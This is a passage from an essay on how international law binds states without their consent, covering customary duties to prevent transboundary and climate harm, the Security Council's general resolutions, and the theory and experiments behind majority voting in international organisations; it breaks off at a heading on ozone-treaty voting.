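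Under these theories, the doubting country could not treat its laboratories as a purely domestic matter. It would have to explain its evidence, listen to people who might suffer from a leak, and negotiate. It should take any free precaution that would make its neighbours safer. Benvenisti's exception for catastrophes might require more, but he does not say how likely a catastrophe has to be. After taking all these steps, the country could probably still refuse inspections.

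The theory has some judicial support. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 climate opinion, but Völkerrechtsblog points out that the Court was describing present generations and interpreting other rules, not creating a separate duty. Benvenisti (2026) still argues in *Trustees of Humanity* that the opinion supports his theory in several important respects.

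### Who decides, and what if they are wrong?

It is fairly easy to agree that states must try to prevent global disasters, but much harder to decide whether a particular rule is worth the burden it imposes. Every possible judge of that question has some weakness. A country that doubts the rule has an interest in avoiding inspections. Other governments have an interest in safety that someone else pays for, and some might exaggerate the danger to damage a rival's industry. Independent scientists could give a less biased estimate of the risk, but they cannot determine from their expertise alone how much a country should spend to reduce it. A court could check whether each side had considered the evidence fairly, but it would need jurisdiction, which today usually depends on consent.

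Any of these judges may be wrong, so it matters which mistakes the world can correct. Sayapin's *International Law for a Fragile World*, a 2026 essay on climate change, argues that consent-based law assumes that harm can be stopped, repaired or compensated, and that each state can choose how much risk to accept. Climate change violates both assumptions. An extinct species does not come back, and one country's lawful development may make another uninhabitable. Sayapin concludes that consent cannot be the "sole foundation" of international law's legitimacy when some states' choices endanger the existence of other states, as well as future generations that have no say.

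If most states want to inspect laboratories that they believe could cause a pandemic, and one country doubts the danger, the claim that each people should decide for itself is weaker because that country cannot accept the risk only for its own citizens. The possibility of irreversible harm is also a reason to be cautious when the evidence is uncertain. If the majority is wrong, the country will have wasted some money and can stop the inspections later, but if the country is wrong, the deaths cannot be undone. This supports a rule that lapses unless new evidence justifies it.

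The argument applies only if the rule is easy to reverse. An order to destroy the last samples of a virus, for example, might permanently prevent useful research. The possibility of irreversible harm also cannot justify a rule by itself, because governments could then impose almost anything by imagining a terrible enough disaster. They need some evidence that the risk is real, and Sayapin does not say how much.

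He also does not propose that states bind one another by vote, and he doubts that any single treaty or new institution would be enough. He wants existing law to require more risk assessment and early warning, and to treat financial help for adapting to climate change as an obligation. Adaptation often needs less compulsion than prevention, because a sea wall mainly protects the country that builds it. For prevention, he would interpret due diligence, the duty to use reasonable means to prevent harm, more strictly so that it covers long-term damage with many causes. The doubting country might then have to make its laboratories safer without accepting a new treaty, if a duty to prevent such harm already binds it.

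## Duties that already bind states without a treaty

Customary international law and the United Nations Security Council already bind states to some rules they never ratified, even without the reforms that Pavel and Dworkin proposed. The country that doubts the danger of its virus laboratories may therefore have a legal duty to contain the viruses, although it has accepted no treaty on inspecting the laboratories.

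### How a practice becomes law

A customary rule requires general and consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law demands it (*opinio juris*). Governments nearly everywhere receive a visiting president with a guard of honour, but they do it out of courtesy, so omitting it would break no law. Customary rules have no official text or starting date. Lawyers look for evidence of them in statutes, diplomatic protests, court judgments and votes in international organisations.

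In 1969 the International Court of Justice explained in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases how a treaty rule can become custom. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, which gives each point to the state with the nearest coast. Germany's coast curves inward between theirs, so the method would have left it only a small wedge of seabed. Equidistance appeared in Article 6 of a 1958 convention that Germany had signed but not ratified. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule bound Germany anyway.

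The Court held that a treaty rule can come to bind states outside the treaty if it meets demanding conditions. The provision must be of a kind that could serve as a general rule of law. State practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, include the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and show that states regard the rule as an obligation. The equidistance rule in Article 6 did not meet these conditions. Article 6 required states to try to agree first, and the convention allowed reservations to it, which suggested that the drafters had not considered it general law. Only 39 states had joined the convention. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance, but over half of the states concerned were or soon became parties, so they were presumably applying the treaty.

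As more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it whose behaviour could show that its rules bind states even without the treaty. Nearly every state has joined the main climate treaties, so by this test state conduct is poor evidence of customary climate law.

Fishing zones became custom much faster. In 1985 the Court recognised the two-hundred-mile exclusive economic zone as customary law, three years after states adopted the Convention on the Law of the Sea and nine years before it came into force. The United States, which had once opposed such zones, proclaimed its own in 1983 and has never joined the convention.

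### The persistent objector

A state can avoid being bound by a new custom if it objects early and keeps objecting. The usual authority is a 1951 judgment in a dispute over Norway's coastal waters. Britain argued that a state could claim all the water in a bay only if the bay's mouth was no more than ten miles wide. The Court found no such general rule and added that the rule could not have bound Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 restatement of the doctrine, the state must object while the custom is forming, express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. An objection does not exempt a state from a peremptory norm, so South Africa could not use the doctrine to defend apartheid.

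Whether custom binds a state without its consent depends on the state. Besson's idea of tacit consent fits a state that said nothing because it approved of a new custom. It fits badly if the state never noticed the custom, and not at all if the state became independent after the custom had formed.

A state that changes its mind after a custom has formed also remains bound, although it could leave most treaties by giving notice. Custom therefore works like an opt-out rule whose deadline is never announced. It can bind states that never agreed to it, but a state that persistently objects while the custom is forming can escape, and for catastrophic risks that is often the state that matters most. The doubting country could avoid a new custom of laboratory inspections in this way, but it is too late to object to the older duty not to harm its neighbours.

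### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal declared that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also capped the smelter's hourly sulphur emissions at levels that varied with the season and the wind.

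Later cases widened the duty. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. In 1996 it held that states must also respect the environment of areas outside any state's control. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, it held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

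On 23 July 2025 the Court applied the duty to greenhouse gases in a unanimous opinion requested by the General Assembly (*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, United Nations, 2025). Participating states generally agreed that they had a duty to prevent significant environmental harm. Some argued that it covered only direct harm from one country to another, like the smelter's fumes. Others argued that the climate treaties had replaced general law on the subject. The Court rejected both arguments.

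The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, assessed by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Many small contributions can together create such a risk, even if each state's share of responsibility is hard to determine. A state therefore cannot escape the duty by arguing that its own emissions would make little difference.

Once the duty applies, it requires due diligence, not a guaranteed result. A state's emissions may rise despite its best efforts or fall only because of a recession, so the trend alone does not show whether the state has complied. The Court called the standard for the climate "stringent" because the risk is urgent, affects every state and is beyond scientific dispute. A state must pass laws capable of bringing deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions, and enforce them against private companies. It must also seek out the relevant science, use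 readily available technology, assess the climate effects of particularly significant projects and sometimes consult other states about them. Richer states must do more, but limited means do not excuse a state altogether.

Lawyers also invoke the prevention duty for solar geoengineering and, more controversially, for advanced AI. If the duty extends to laboratory leaks, the doubting country would probably have to investigate the risk, regulate its laboratories strictly and consult its neighbours. Its own estimate of 1 in a million would not by itself exempt it, because the Court requires the existence of a risk to be "determined objectively" and does not let a state disregard plausible signs of danger. But the opinion would not oblige the country to admit foreign inspectors.

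The Court extended the duty from smelter fumes to the world's climate mainly by deduction. As Mayer (2026) explains in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, it started with the general duty to prevent environmental harm, observed that the climate is part of the environment, and concluded that the duty covers the climate. It did not ask whether states were cutting emissions because they thought custom required it, although it had asked that kind of question in 1969. The deduction is reasonable, since general rules routinely apply to situations nobody foresaw. But a rule that states accepted for fumes and rivers now governs their whole energy policy, which makes it harder to say that they consented to it.

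### Who can complain, and about what

States owe this duty to all other states, so any state may accuse another of breaching it. Lawyers call such obligations *erga omnes*, "towards all". A state that wasn't injured itself can demand that the other state stop, promise not to repeat the breach, and compensate those harmed, but it can't claim compensation for itself.

To win compensation, a state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and its loss. Suppose a flood causes $1 billion of damage and scientists attribute half of it to climate change. One state produced 20 per cent of all emissions, and a quarter of its emissions exceeded what due diligence allowed. A court that divided the loss in proportion would award $25 million. The International Court of Justice prescribed no such formula, though it said that science can often establish the link between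 a disaster and climate change. The share of emissions that exceeded due diligence would be the hardest figure to prove, because emitting greenhouse gases is unlawful only when a state fails to take the care the law requires.

### The United States after Paris

The United States is a good test of these duties because it is the world's second-largest emitter and the largest historically, according to Harvard EELP. On 27 January 2025 it gave notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). On 27 February 2026 it gave notice that it was also leaving the agreement's 1992 parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). In December 2026 the country is therefore outside the Paris Agreement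 but still a party to the convention. It signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it (Carbon Brief, *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*).

A later president could not simply rejoin the Paris Agreement once the second withdrawal takes effect, because only parties to the convention can join it (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026).

A state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, it also keeps any duty in the treaty that exists independently of the treaty. The International Court of Justice applied the same idea in the 1986 Nicaragua case to the United States, which has not ratified the Convention. The United States had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties from the Court's jurisdiction, so the Court judged US conduct by the parallel customary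 rules.

The 2025 opinion treats custom in the same way. Customary obligations are the same for every state, but a state outside the climate treaties cannot rely on their detailed rules and must do more to show that it is complying.

| | Party to the Paris Agreement | State outside the climate treaties |
|---|---|---|
| National target | Must submit one and make it more demanding every five years | Need not submit one, but must co-operate in good faith on targets or on a method for setting them |
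| Effort | Stringent due diligence | Stringent due diligence |
| Finance | Developed states must support developing ones | No specific duty to pay, only a general duty to co-operate |
| Showing compliance | Full compliance with the treaties suggests that it also meets custom | Must prove that its policies meet custom, unless it co-operates as a party would |

The United States could argue that it is a persistent objector. *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025) reproduces a commentary that lists the country among the large emitters that wanted the Court to consider only the climate treaties. But the United States would have trouble showing that it objected in time, since it relied on the basic duty in the Trail Smelter dispute. Its real objection is to applying an old rule to a new problem, and the persistent objector doctrine does not clearly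 cover that.

It is less clear how a court would decide whether American policy falls short. Mayer describes two methods. In one, a court works out the state's fair share of global emissions cuts. The Dutch Supreme Court did something like this in 2019, when it required the Netherlands to cut emissions by 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. Most other courts have not followed it, mostly because they thought setting a target exceeded their role or competence. Judge Nolte, who took part in the 2025 opinion, denied that custom alone can create fixed numerical obligations.

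Mayer prefers the other method, which he thinks is implicit in the opinion. A court would look for evidence that a state was taking care, such as a long-term strategy, medium-term targets, policies consistent with those targets and proper assessment of new projects. If a state repeatedly failed to take such steps, the court would presume a breach unless the state showed otherwise. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in 2024, when it ruled against Switzerland because of "critical lacunae" in its climate policy.

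Under this method, judges check whether a government's conduct is consistent, which they do well. But the method relies partly on the state's own view of its fair share. A court can point to a clear inconsistency when a government promises a large cut and misses it, but not when the government has promised nothing. The lack of a target would still count against the government, as would other signs in the American case. From these a court could find the effort inadequate, but it could not easily say by how much.

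Mayer also criticises the Court for leaving it unclear whether states that fully comply with the climate treaties must do more under custom. The Court said that such compliance "suggests" a state has substantially met its customary duties, but also that the two sets of obligations are independent. Four judges insisted that compliance with the treaties creates no presumption of compliance with custom. Mayer worries that both sides in climate negotiations could quote such vague standards to support their positions, making agreement harder.

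### A peremptory norm on irreversible damage

Twenty days before the World Court's opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published a bolder one, *The Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025). It held that a peremptory norm already prohibits human conduct that may irreversibly upset the balance of the ecosystem on which species depend. Verfassungsblog's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* describes this as the first such finding by an international court. If the court is right, the prohibition binds even states that have persistently objected to it.

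The International Law Commission's 2022 list of peremptory norms, set out in Everyday Human Rights' *Above Every Treaty*, has eight entries, including the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. The list is not exhaustive, but it contains no environmental rule. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights voted four to three to recognize one, with Judges Hernández López, Pérez Goldberg and Sierra Porto dissenting, according to I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*. Hernández López, the court's president, said when presenting the opinion that massive and irreversible harm "demands universal and effective legal responses" (Euronews, 2025), but she did not think states had accepted a peremptory environmental rule.

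Hunter and colleagues excerpt the judges' separate opinions. Three judges in the majority argued that acceptance by the international community does not require every state to agree. They cited environmental declarations and treaties since 1972 and broad support for the Paris Agreement. Hernández López replied that there was no clear and uniform consensus on a rule without exceptions. She added that a duty owed to all states is not necessarily peremptory, and that environmental law, unlike the ban on torture, works by weighing competing interests. Pérez Goldberg called the finding an "argumental leap of faith".

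The dissenters have the better legal argument. The Paris Agreement lets any party leave on a year's notice, so support for it is weak evidence that states recognise a ban that permits no departure. Judge Gómez, who supplied the fourth vote, came close to conceding the point. She wrote that states had not explicitly prohibited conduct that could cause irreversible damage, and that the majority had used a peremptory norm to fill the gap. The ban is also hard to apply. Much of the warming from carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, but no state can stop emitting it immediately, as it could stop torturing people. A court would still have to decide which emissions the ban covers.

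The International Court of Justice said that states owe the prevention duty to everyone, but went no further. The Inter-American Court's opinion has the most influence in Latin America, where many states expect their judges and officials to follow that court's reading of the American Convention on Human Rights.

### The Security Council as legislator

The Security Council can bind every member of the United Nations much faster than custom can, and under Articles 25 and 103 of the Charter its decisions prevail over other treaties. The Council normally uses this power in particular crises, for example to impose sanctions on a government, but twice in the early 2000s it used the power to make general rules with no end date.

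Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, deny terrorists refuge and freeze their assets. Several of its rules came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified before the attacks. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to secure the materials for making them. Every state must therefore already protect any viruses in its laboratories that could serve as weapons. However, the resolution is aimed at terrorists and smugglers and does not regulate accidental leaks.

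These rules, like other Council decisions, rest on delegated consent. Critics object that members authorized the Council to deal with particular threats to peace, not to legislate. The Charter's wording does not settle the dispute, because it lets the Council decide what counts as a threat and does not require the threat to come from a named state. Governments have also mostly gone along with the two resolutions, which makes the objection harder to sustain now than in 2001.

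A more persistent objection is that the Council represents UN members badly. Nine votes out of fifteen are enough to pass a resolution if no permanent member vetoes it, and the other 178 member states have no vote. Each of the five permanent members can block any rule that would constrain it. Each can also block the repeal of a rule with no end date, even if every other member wants it repealed. In the debate before resolution 1540, India and Pakistan questioned the Council's right to legislate on weapons that its permanent members possessed. Pakistan, then an elected member, still voted for the resolution. Critics of resolution 1373 add that it did not define terrorism, which left governments free to use the resolution against their political opponents. No court has general power to review what the Council does.

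The Council can therefore act quickly when the great powers all fear the same outsiders, but it is much less useful when the danger comes from those powers. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution on climate change and security that had twelve votes in favour and would not have required any state to cut its emissions.

### What these duties leave undone

Customary international law does not set numerical limits or targets. The Trail Smelter tribunal could set hourly limits because the two governments had asked it to and it was dealing with one factory. Under the 2025 opinion, states are to work together to agree on targets or a method for setting them.

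Without an agreed method, states can act in good faith and still together emit too much. Suppose one country has 300 million people and emits 60 units a year, while another has 900 million and emits 40. They must halve their combined emissions to 50 units. The first country proposes that both cut by half, which would leave the first with 30 units. The second proposes equal emissions per person, which would leave the second with 37.5. Each proposal is defensible, but if each country follows its own, they will emit 67.5 units, over a third more than the limit. "Stringent" due diligence rules out doing very little, but it does not determine which proposal the countries should follow.

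Verification is also weaker outside a treaty. When the United States leaves the framework convention, its treaty duty to report its emissions will lapse. Customary law will still require it to assess the climate effects of its most significant projects, but each state decides in its own law what an assessment must contain. Verification is somewhat stronger under Resolution 1540, because the Security Council created a committee to collect national reports, but the committee has no inspectors to check them.

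Enforcement still usually depends on consent. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it, and in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment. An advisory opinion does not order any particular state to do anything. In May 2026 the General Assembly welcomed the climate opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, but its resolution cannot compel compliance either.

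National courts have more power over their own governments. In August 2025 a federal court in Brazil relied heavily on the Inter-American opinion when it suspended the operating licences of a coal mine and power station until the authorities considered their climate effects. That decision is under appeal. In June 2026 Costa Rica's constitutional court gave its government eighteen months to add climate risks to its rules on environmental assessment. Both orders mainly require governments to examine emissions before approving projects, and neither sets a national limit on emissions.

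## When majority voting among states works in theory and experiment

Customary law may require states to cut their emissions, but it does not specify by how much. A vote could set the amount. If states agreed beforehand to accept the result, their delegated consent would bind outvoted states, and no single country could hold out for better terms. Whether this would improve on the consent requirement depends on how often majorities choose badly and whether outvoted states comply.

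### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the basic trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing which decisions the group will face. Some decisions will go against this person. The expected harm from those decisions falls as the rule requires more members to agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity, because each member can block any decision. But the time and effort spent reaching agreement rise with the number who must agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement.

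Suppose a rule requires six votes out of ten, and each state expects to lose 12 units a year from decisions that go against it and 2 from bargaining. If the rule requires eight votes, it expects to lose 5 from each. Under unanimity it loses nothing from decisions that go against it but 30 from bargaining, including the value of agreements that never happen. The totals are 14, 10 and 30, so requiring eight votes is the best of these rules. If each state lost only 8 from bargaining under unanimity, unanimity would be better.

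Bargaining becomes much harder as a voting rule approaches unanimity, because members can hold out for more. As Buchanan and Tullock explain in another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, if a member of a majority coalition demands too much, the others can replace that member with someone from outside it. Under unanimity no member is replaceable, so each can try to capture the whole gain. They give the example of towns that allow an exception to a zoning rule unless 20 per cent of the nearby property owners protest. Getting the consent of 80 per cent of the owners is much easier than getting the consent of all of them, since no single owner is essential.

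International negotiators face the same difficulty. *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* (Meyer 2014) describes the 2010 Kampala talks on adding the crime of aggression to the Rome Statute. In practice the participants needed consensus, so states that wanted weaker amendments could extract concessions, although some of them probably never intended to ratify the result. Meyer argues that consensus also helps states trade concessions over time. A developing country can accept stronger patents now in return for cuts in farm subsidies later, because it can block the later agreement if the cuts are missing.

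Lower thresholds also let through more of the harmful rules that a veto would stop. Suppose four states would each gain 2 from a rule and a fifth would lose 20, leaving the group 12 worse off. The rule would pass even if a four-fifths majority were required, because votes count how many states gain but not how much. It would fail under unanimity, since the four could offer the fifth at most 8 in compensation. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat unanimous agreement, with compensation allowed, as the test of whether a change really benefits the group.

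In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) argue that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory, because it is hard to let a group decide efficiently and also protect its members. They think quadratic voting could do both in theory. Voters pay the square of the number of votes they buy, so one vote costs 1 and ten cost 100. Since each extra vote costs more than the last, a state with ten times as much at stake buys about ten times as many votes. The fifth state in the example would cast ten votes for every one cast by each of the other four, and would defeat the rule by ten to four. Posner and Sykes accept that the system may be too unusual for states to adopt soon. It would also favour rich countries, which can more easily afford the votes.

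Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority. They expect people to insist on something close to unanimity when a decision could take away property or rights they already have, and to accept lower thresholds for routine matters. But their reasoning depends on members not knowing whether they will usually win or lose. They admit that it has little relevance to a society divided into permanent coalitions, one of which already has an advantage. A country that depends on oil exports can predict whether most votes on fossil fuels would go its way. The trade-off is therefore a better guide to designing an organization that handles many issues than to designing one devoted to a single issue on which every government knows its side.

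### Why an outvoted state might obey

*Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) models voting when no one can enforce the result, whereas most models assume that someone can. Members of an organization vote on a long series of proposals, and a proposal succeeds only if every member carries it out. A common external tariff works somewhat like this, since goods can enter an economic union through a single country that refuses to charge it. A member that loses a vote can comply and accept being worse off for now, or it can defect, which ends cooperation and loses it all the later benefits of membership.

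In simplified form, an outvoted state complies if

C ≤ V × d / (1 − d)

Here C is the state's net loss from obeying this decision, and V is the average value of membership per period. The discount factor, d, is the value the state puts today on receiving 1 in the next period. Suppose V is 2 and d is 0.9. The next period's benefit is then worth 1.8 today, the following period's is worth 1.62, and all future periods together are worth 18. The state would obey a decision that left it 15 worse off, as the pollution limit left the fifth state in the earlier example, but it would defy one that left it 25 worse off.

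The limit is very sensitive to the discount factor d, falling to 8 if d is 0.8 and rising to 38 if d is 0.95. The discount factor depends on more than patience. A government that expects to lose power soon has less reason to protect its country's future benefits. Members also have less to lose if their organization rarely makes decisions. If the organization in the example made a decision worth 2 only once every five years, the discount factor between decisions would be about 0.59 and the limit would fall to about 2.9.

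This condition gives states some protection against bad rules. With a limit of 18, the state that would lose 20 so that four others could gain 2 each would disobey. But it would also disobey a rule under which it lost 25 and the others gained 100 in total, because the limit depends only on what the loser has at stake.

### When unanimity is the best rule available

Requiring a larger majority can fail to make up for weak enforcement, as an example shows. Suppose each of ten states has an 80 per cent chance of favouring any proposal, independently of the others. If a proposal passes and every state complies, each supporter gains 4 and each opponent loses 8. The group as a whole then gains 4 with seven supporters but loses 8 with six, so the best rule would require seven votes if someone could enforce the result. The table shows what happens without enforcement when d is 0.85.

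| Votes required | Proposals that pass | Average gain per member from each proposal | Largest loss a member would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88% | 1.74 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 68% | 1.66 | 9.4 |
| 9 | 38% | 1.18 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.43 | (nobody loses) |

The losers comply if the rule requires seven or eight votes, because their loss of 8 is below the limit, but not if it requires nine. A higher threshold means fewer losers, but each still loses 8, and membership is worth less because fewer good proposals pass. Only unanimity removes the temptation to defect, because no state has to act against its will.

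If d falls to 0.8, the limit under the seven-vote rule drops to 7.0 and no majority rule works. The ten states then do best with unanimity, although it brings them only a quarter of what they would gain by obeying the seven-vote rule. In an earlier version of their article, Maggi and Morelli (2003) proved that the best self-enforcing rule is always either unanimity or the rule that would be best with enforcement. This is a serious answer to Guzman's complaint that the consent requirement blocks valuable rules. The requirement does block them, but where enforcement is weak enough, the outvoted states would ignore the rules a majority passed.

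Maggi and Morelli show that states can sometimes relax the constraint by compensating the losers, which makes majority voting possible at somewhat lower discount factors. Compensation cannot remove the constraint, because the winners may refuse to pay and a state that favours a proposal may vote against it to collect compensation. Majority voting is also easier to sustain among countries with similar interests, even though unanimity might seem sufficient for them. Because these countries usually agree, their organization is worth more to them, and a country that occasionally loses a vote has more reason to stay.

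High stakes make majority rule harder to sustain. For some discount factors, the best arrangement is majority rule for routine matters and unanimity for sensitive ones, much as the European Union requires unanimity on foreign policy and the admission of new members. This is a problem for controlling catastrophic risks by majority vote, because a state outvoted on a ban of a powerful weapon or technology may lose more from the ban than it would gain from all the future benefits of membership.

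The evidence on real organizations is mixed. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, reports Blake and Payton's findings on about 300 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005. Small organizations and those concerned with security were more likely to use unanimity, as the model would suggest. Maggi and Morelli also argue that organizations sometimes move from unanimity to majority voting as they grow, and never move back. However, Gould's *What Consensus?* (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 organizations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus. This increase is not quite a return to unanimity, since members that decide by consensus may keep a formal right to call a vote, but it is hard to reconcile with a steady movement towards majority rule.

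A larger difficulty is that the model does not include ordinary free-riding. In its main version a proposal achieves nothing unless everyone takes part, and in another version those who stay out receive no benefit. Emissions cuts help even if some states stay out, and those states benefit too. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling a defector as a more credible punishment than ending all cooperation, but an expelled state would still enjoy the milder climate that the others' cuts produced. Suppose membership's yearly value of 2 consists of 1.5 from the climate and 0.5 from trade. An expelled state then loses only the 0.5, so the largest loss it would accept falls from 18 to 4.5. Majority voting on emissions is therefore much more likely to work in an organization that can also withhold something its members want.

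Outvoted states can often leave lawfully too. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among organizations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted vote. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weak states. This right makes those states more willing to join but also limits how much a majority can demand of them.

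### Voting on what to leave behind

In these models states care only about themselves. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studied how voting works when some people also care about those who come after them. Each player in a group of five could take up to 20 units from a shared pool of 100. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. There was an 80 per cent chance that another group would follow. Taking more than a fair share of 10 units harmed only later players.

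When the players decided individually, 68 per cent of them took 10 or less, but in most groups a minority took more and ruined the pool. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only 4 had a full pool to pass on. Two full pools were left by the third generation, and none by the fourth.

In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount and all five received the median, or middle, proposal. Every pool survived to the end of its game. Under this rule, three moderate players, those who propose 10 or less, are enough to save the pool, while individual choice generally requires all five to be moderate. If 68 per cent of players are moderate, a randomly chosen group has about a 15 per cent chance of containing five of them but an 81 per cent chance of containing at least three. Voting also raised the proportion of moderate players to 88 per cent, which increases the chance of having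 at least three to almost 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues think some players would restrain themselves only if they knew the others would have to do the same.

Hauser and colleagues then tried a vote that bound only three of the five players. The other two took whatever they liked without learning the result. If the three voters took 10 each, the others could safely take only 20 between them, so one greedy player could easily ruin the pool. Far fewer pools survived. In simulations that repeatedly sampled the players' actual decisions, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted fifteen generations under the partial vote, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, which also left some countries unbound.

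The full vote also held up fairly well when groups had to give up more to preserve the pool. The researchers lowered the amount a group could safely take from 50 units to 40 and then 30. Each reduction cut a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points, but voting still did much better than individual choice had at 50.

This is good evidence that a binding vote can stop a few people from ruining a shared resource, but the players had no way to disobey, so it is not evidence that states would obey one. The result also depends on most voters being fairly unselfish. If only 40 per cent of players were moderate, fewer than a third of groups would contain three of them, and a pool would seldom last beyond a generation or two. Governments voting on emissions have far more to lose than these players did, and they answer to citizens who are alive now. Hauser and colleagues note that, among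 128 countries, the more democratic ones tend to have more sustainable energy policies, but this correlation concerns politics within countries.

Another way to protect later groups is to give them a representative. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Kamijo and colleagues asked one player in each group of three to represent future generations. Groups with a representative made more sustainable choices. This could help where voters are short-sighted but open to persuasion, though a representative with one vote in three cannot stop two people determined to take everything.

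### How to count the votes

Hauser's players had one vote each and equal shares of the pool. States are much less equal, so the way an organization counts votes can decide who wins. In a hypothetical group of five states, one has 70 per cent of the people and 24 per cent of the economy, another has 24 per cent of the people and 70 per cent of the economy, and the other three each have 2 per cent of both.

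| Rule | Who can pass a proposal | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Any three states | Any three states |
| Votes by population | The populous state alone | The populous state alone |
| Votes by economic size | The rich state alone | The rich state alone |
| Majority of states and of people | The populous state and any two others | The populous state alone, or any three states |
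| Four-fifths of states | Any four states | Any two states |

Giving each state one vote favours people in small countries. Here, three governments with 6 per cent of the population can impose a rule on the rest. Weighting votes by population corrects this but lets the largest countries dominate the smaller ones. Christiano objected, for example, that China could always outvote Vietnam. Weighting by economic size makes it easier to attract the countries that would pay for most of the work, but poorer countries have often opposed it. Forethought notes that the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on economic size, requires 85 per cent of the votes to change its founding agreement, and that only the United States has enough votes to block a change alone.

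A double majority prevents small countries from outvoting most of the world's people and one very populous country from legislating for everyone. The Council of the European Union usually requires 55 per cent of its members, representing 65 per cent of the population, and Dworkin's four majorities extend the same idea. But each added majority lets more groups block a decision, and supermajorities favour whoever benefits from the existing rules. In the example, two small states with 4 per cent of the people can stop any decision that needs the support of four-fifths of the states.

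A fair distribution of votes may not be one that powerful states will obey. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett 2020) extends Maggi and Morelli's model to unequal countries and finds that the best self-enforcing arrangement can be weighted voting. In one version, which counts only the welfare of the founding states, a small council much like the Security Council makes the decisions, and other states take turns sitting on it. Maggi and Morelli expect that countries with little to lose from an organization's collapse may need a veto. Strong states may therefore get more protection against a majority than weak states, which have the stronger claim to it, because strong states are harder to punish. For nuclear weapons, this could mean giving a veto to the states that it is most important to restrain.

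Even among countries of the same size, a majority of governments may represent a minority of people. Suppose there are five countries of 100 million people each. Three governments vote for a proposal that 51 per cent of their citizens support, and two vote against it with the support of all their citizens. The proposal passes even though only 153 million of the 500 million people, or 31 per cent, support it. Raising the threshold to four-fifths would not fully solve the problem, because four governments with 51 per cent support at home would still represent only 41 per cent of the total population. Dictatorships add to the problem because nobody can be sure what their citizens want.

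*The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022) models two-stage votes of this kind, in which people vote within groups and each group then casts its weight. A group may give all its weight to the side that won its internal vote, or divide the weight in proportion to its members' votes. If the five countries divided their votes, the proposal would get 31 per cent and fail. But a government that did this while the others each gave all their weight to one side would lose influence, so each has a reason not to go first. A double majority doesn't help, because it counts all 100 million people in a country as supporters once their government votes yes.

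## Voting, opt-outs and consensus in ozone, health, shipping and climate law

Several treaties already allow a majority to bind the states it outvotes. Nearly all of them also give those states a way to avoid being bound, and some have voting rules that their members have never used.

| Decision | Votes needed if consensus fails | What the losing side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on chemicals the ozone treaty already covers | Two-thirds, including majorities of both developing and other countries | Leave the treaty on a year's notice |
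| Whaling limits | Three-quarters | Object within a deadline, or leave |
| World Health Organization regulations | Simple majority | Reject them within a deadline |
| Rules on pollution from ships | Two-thirds | Refuse them before they take effect |
| Decisions at the UN climate talks | No agreed rule, so consensus | No country can lose a vote |

### Ozone: a vote that nobody has called

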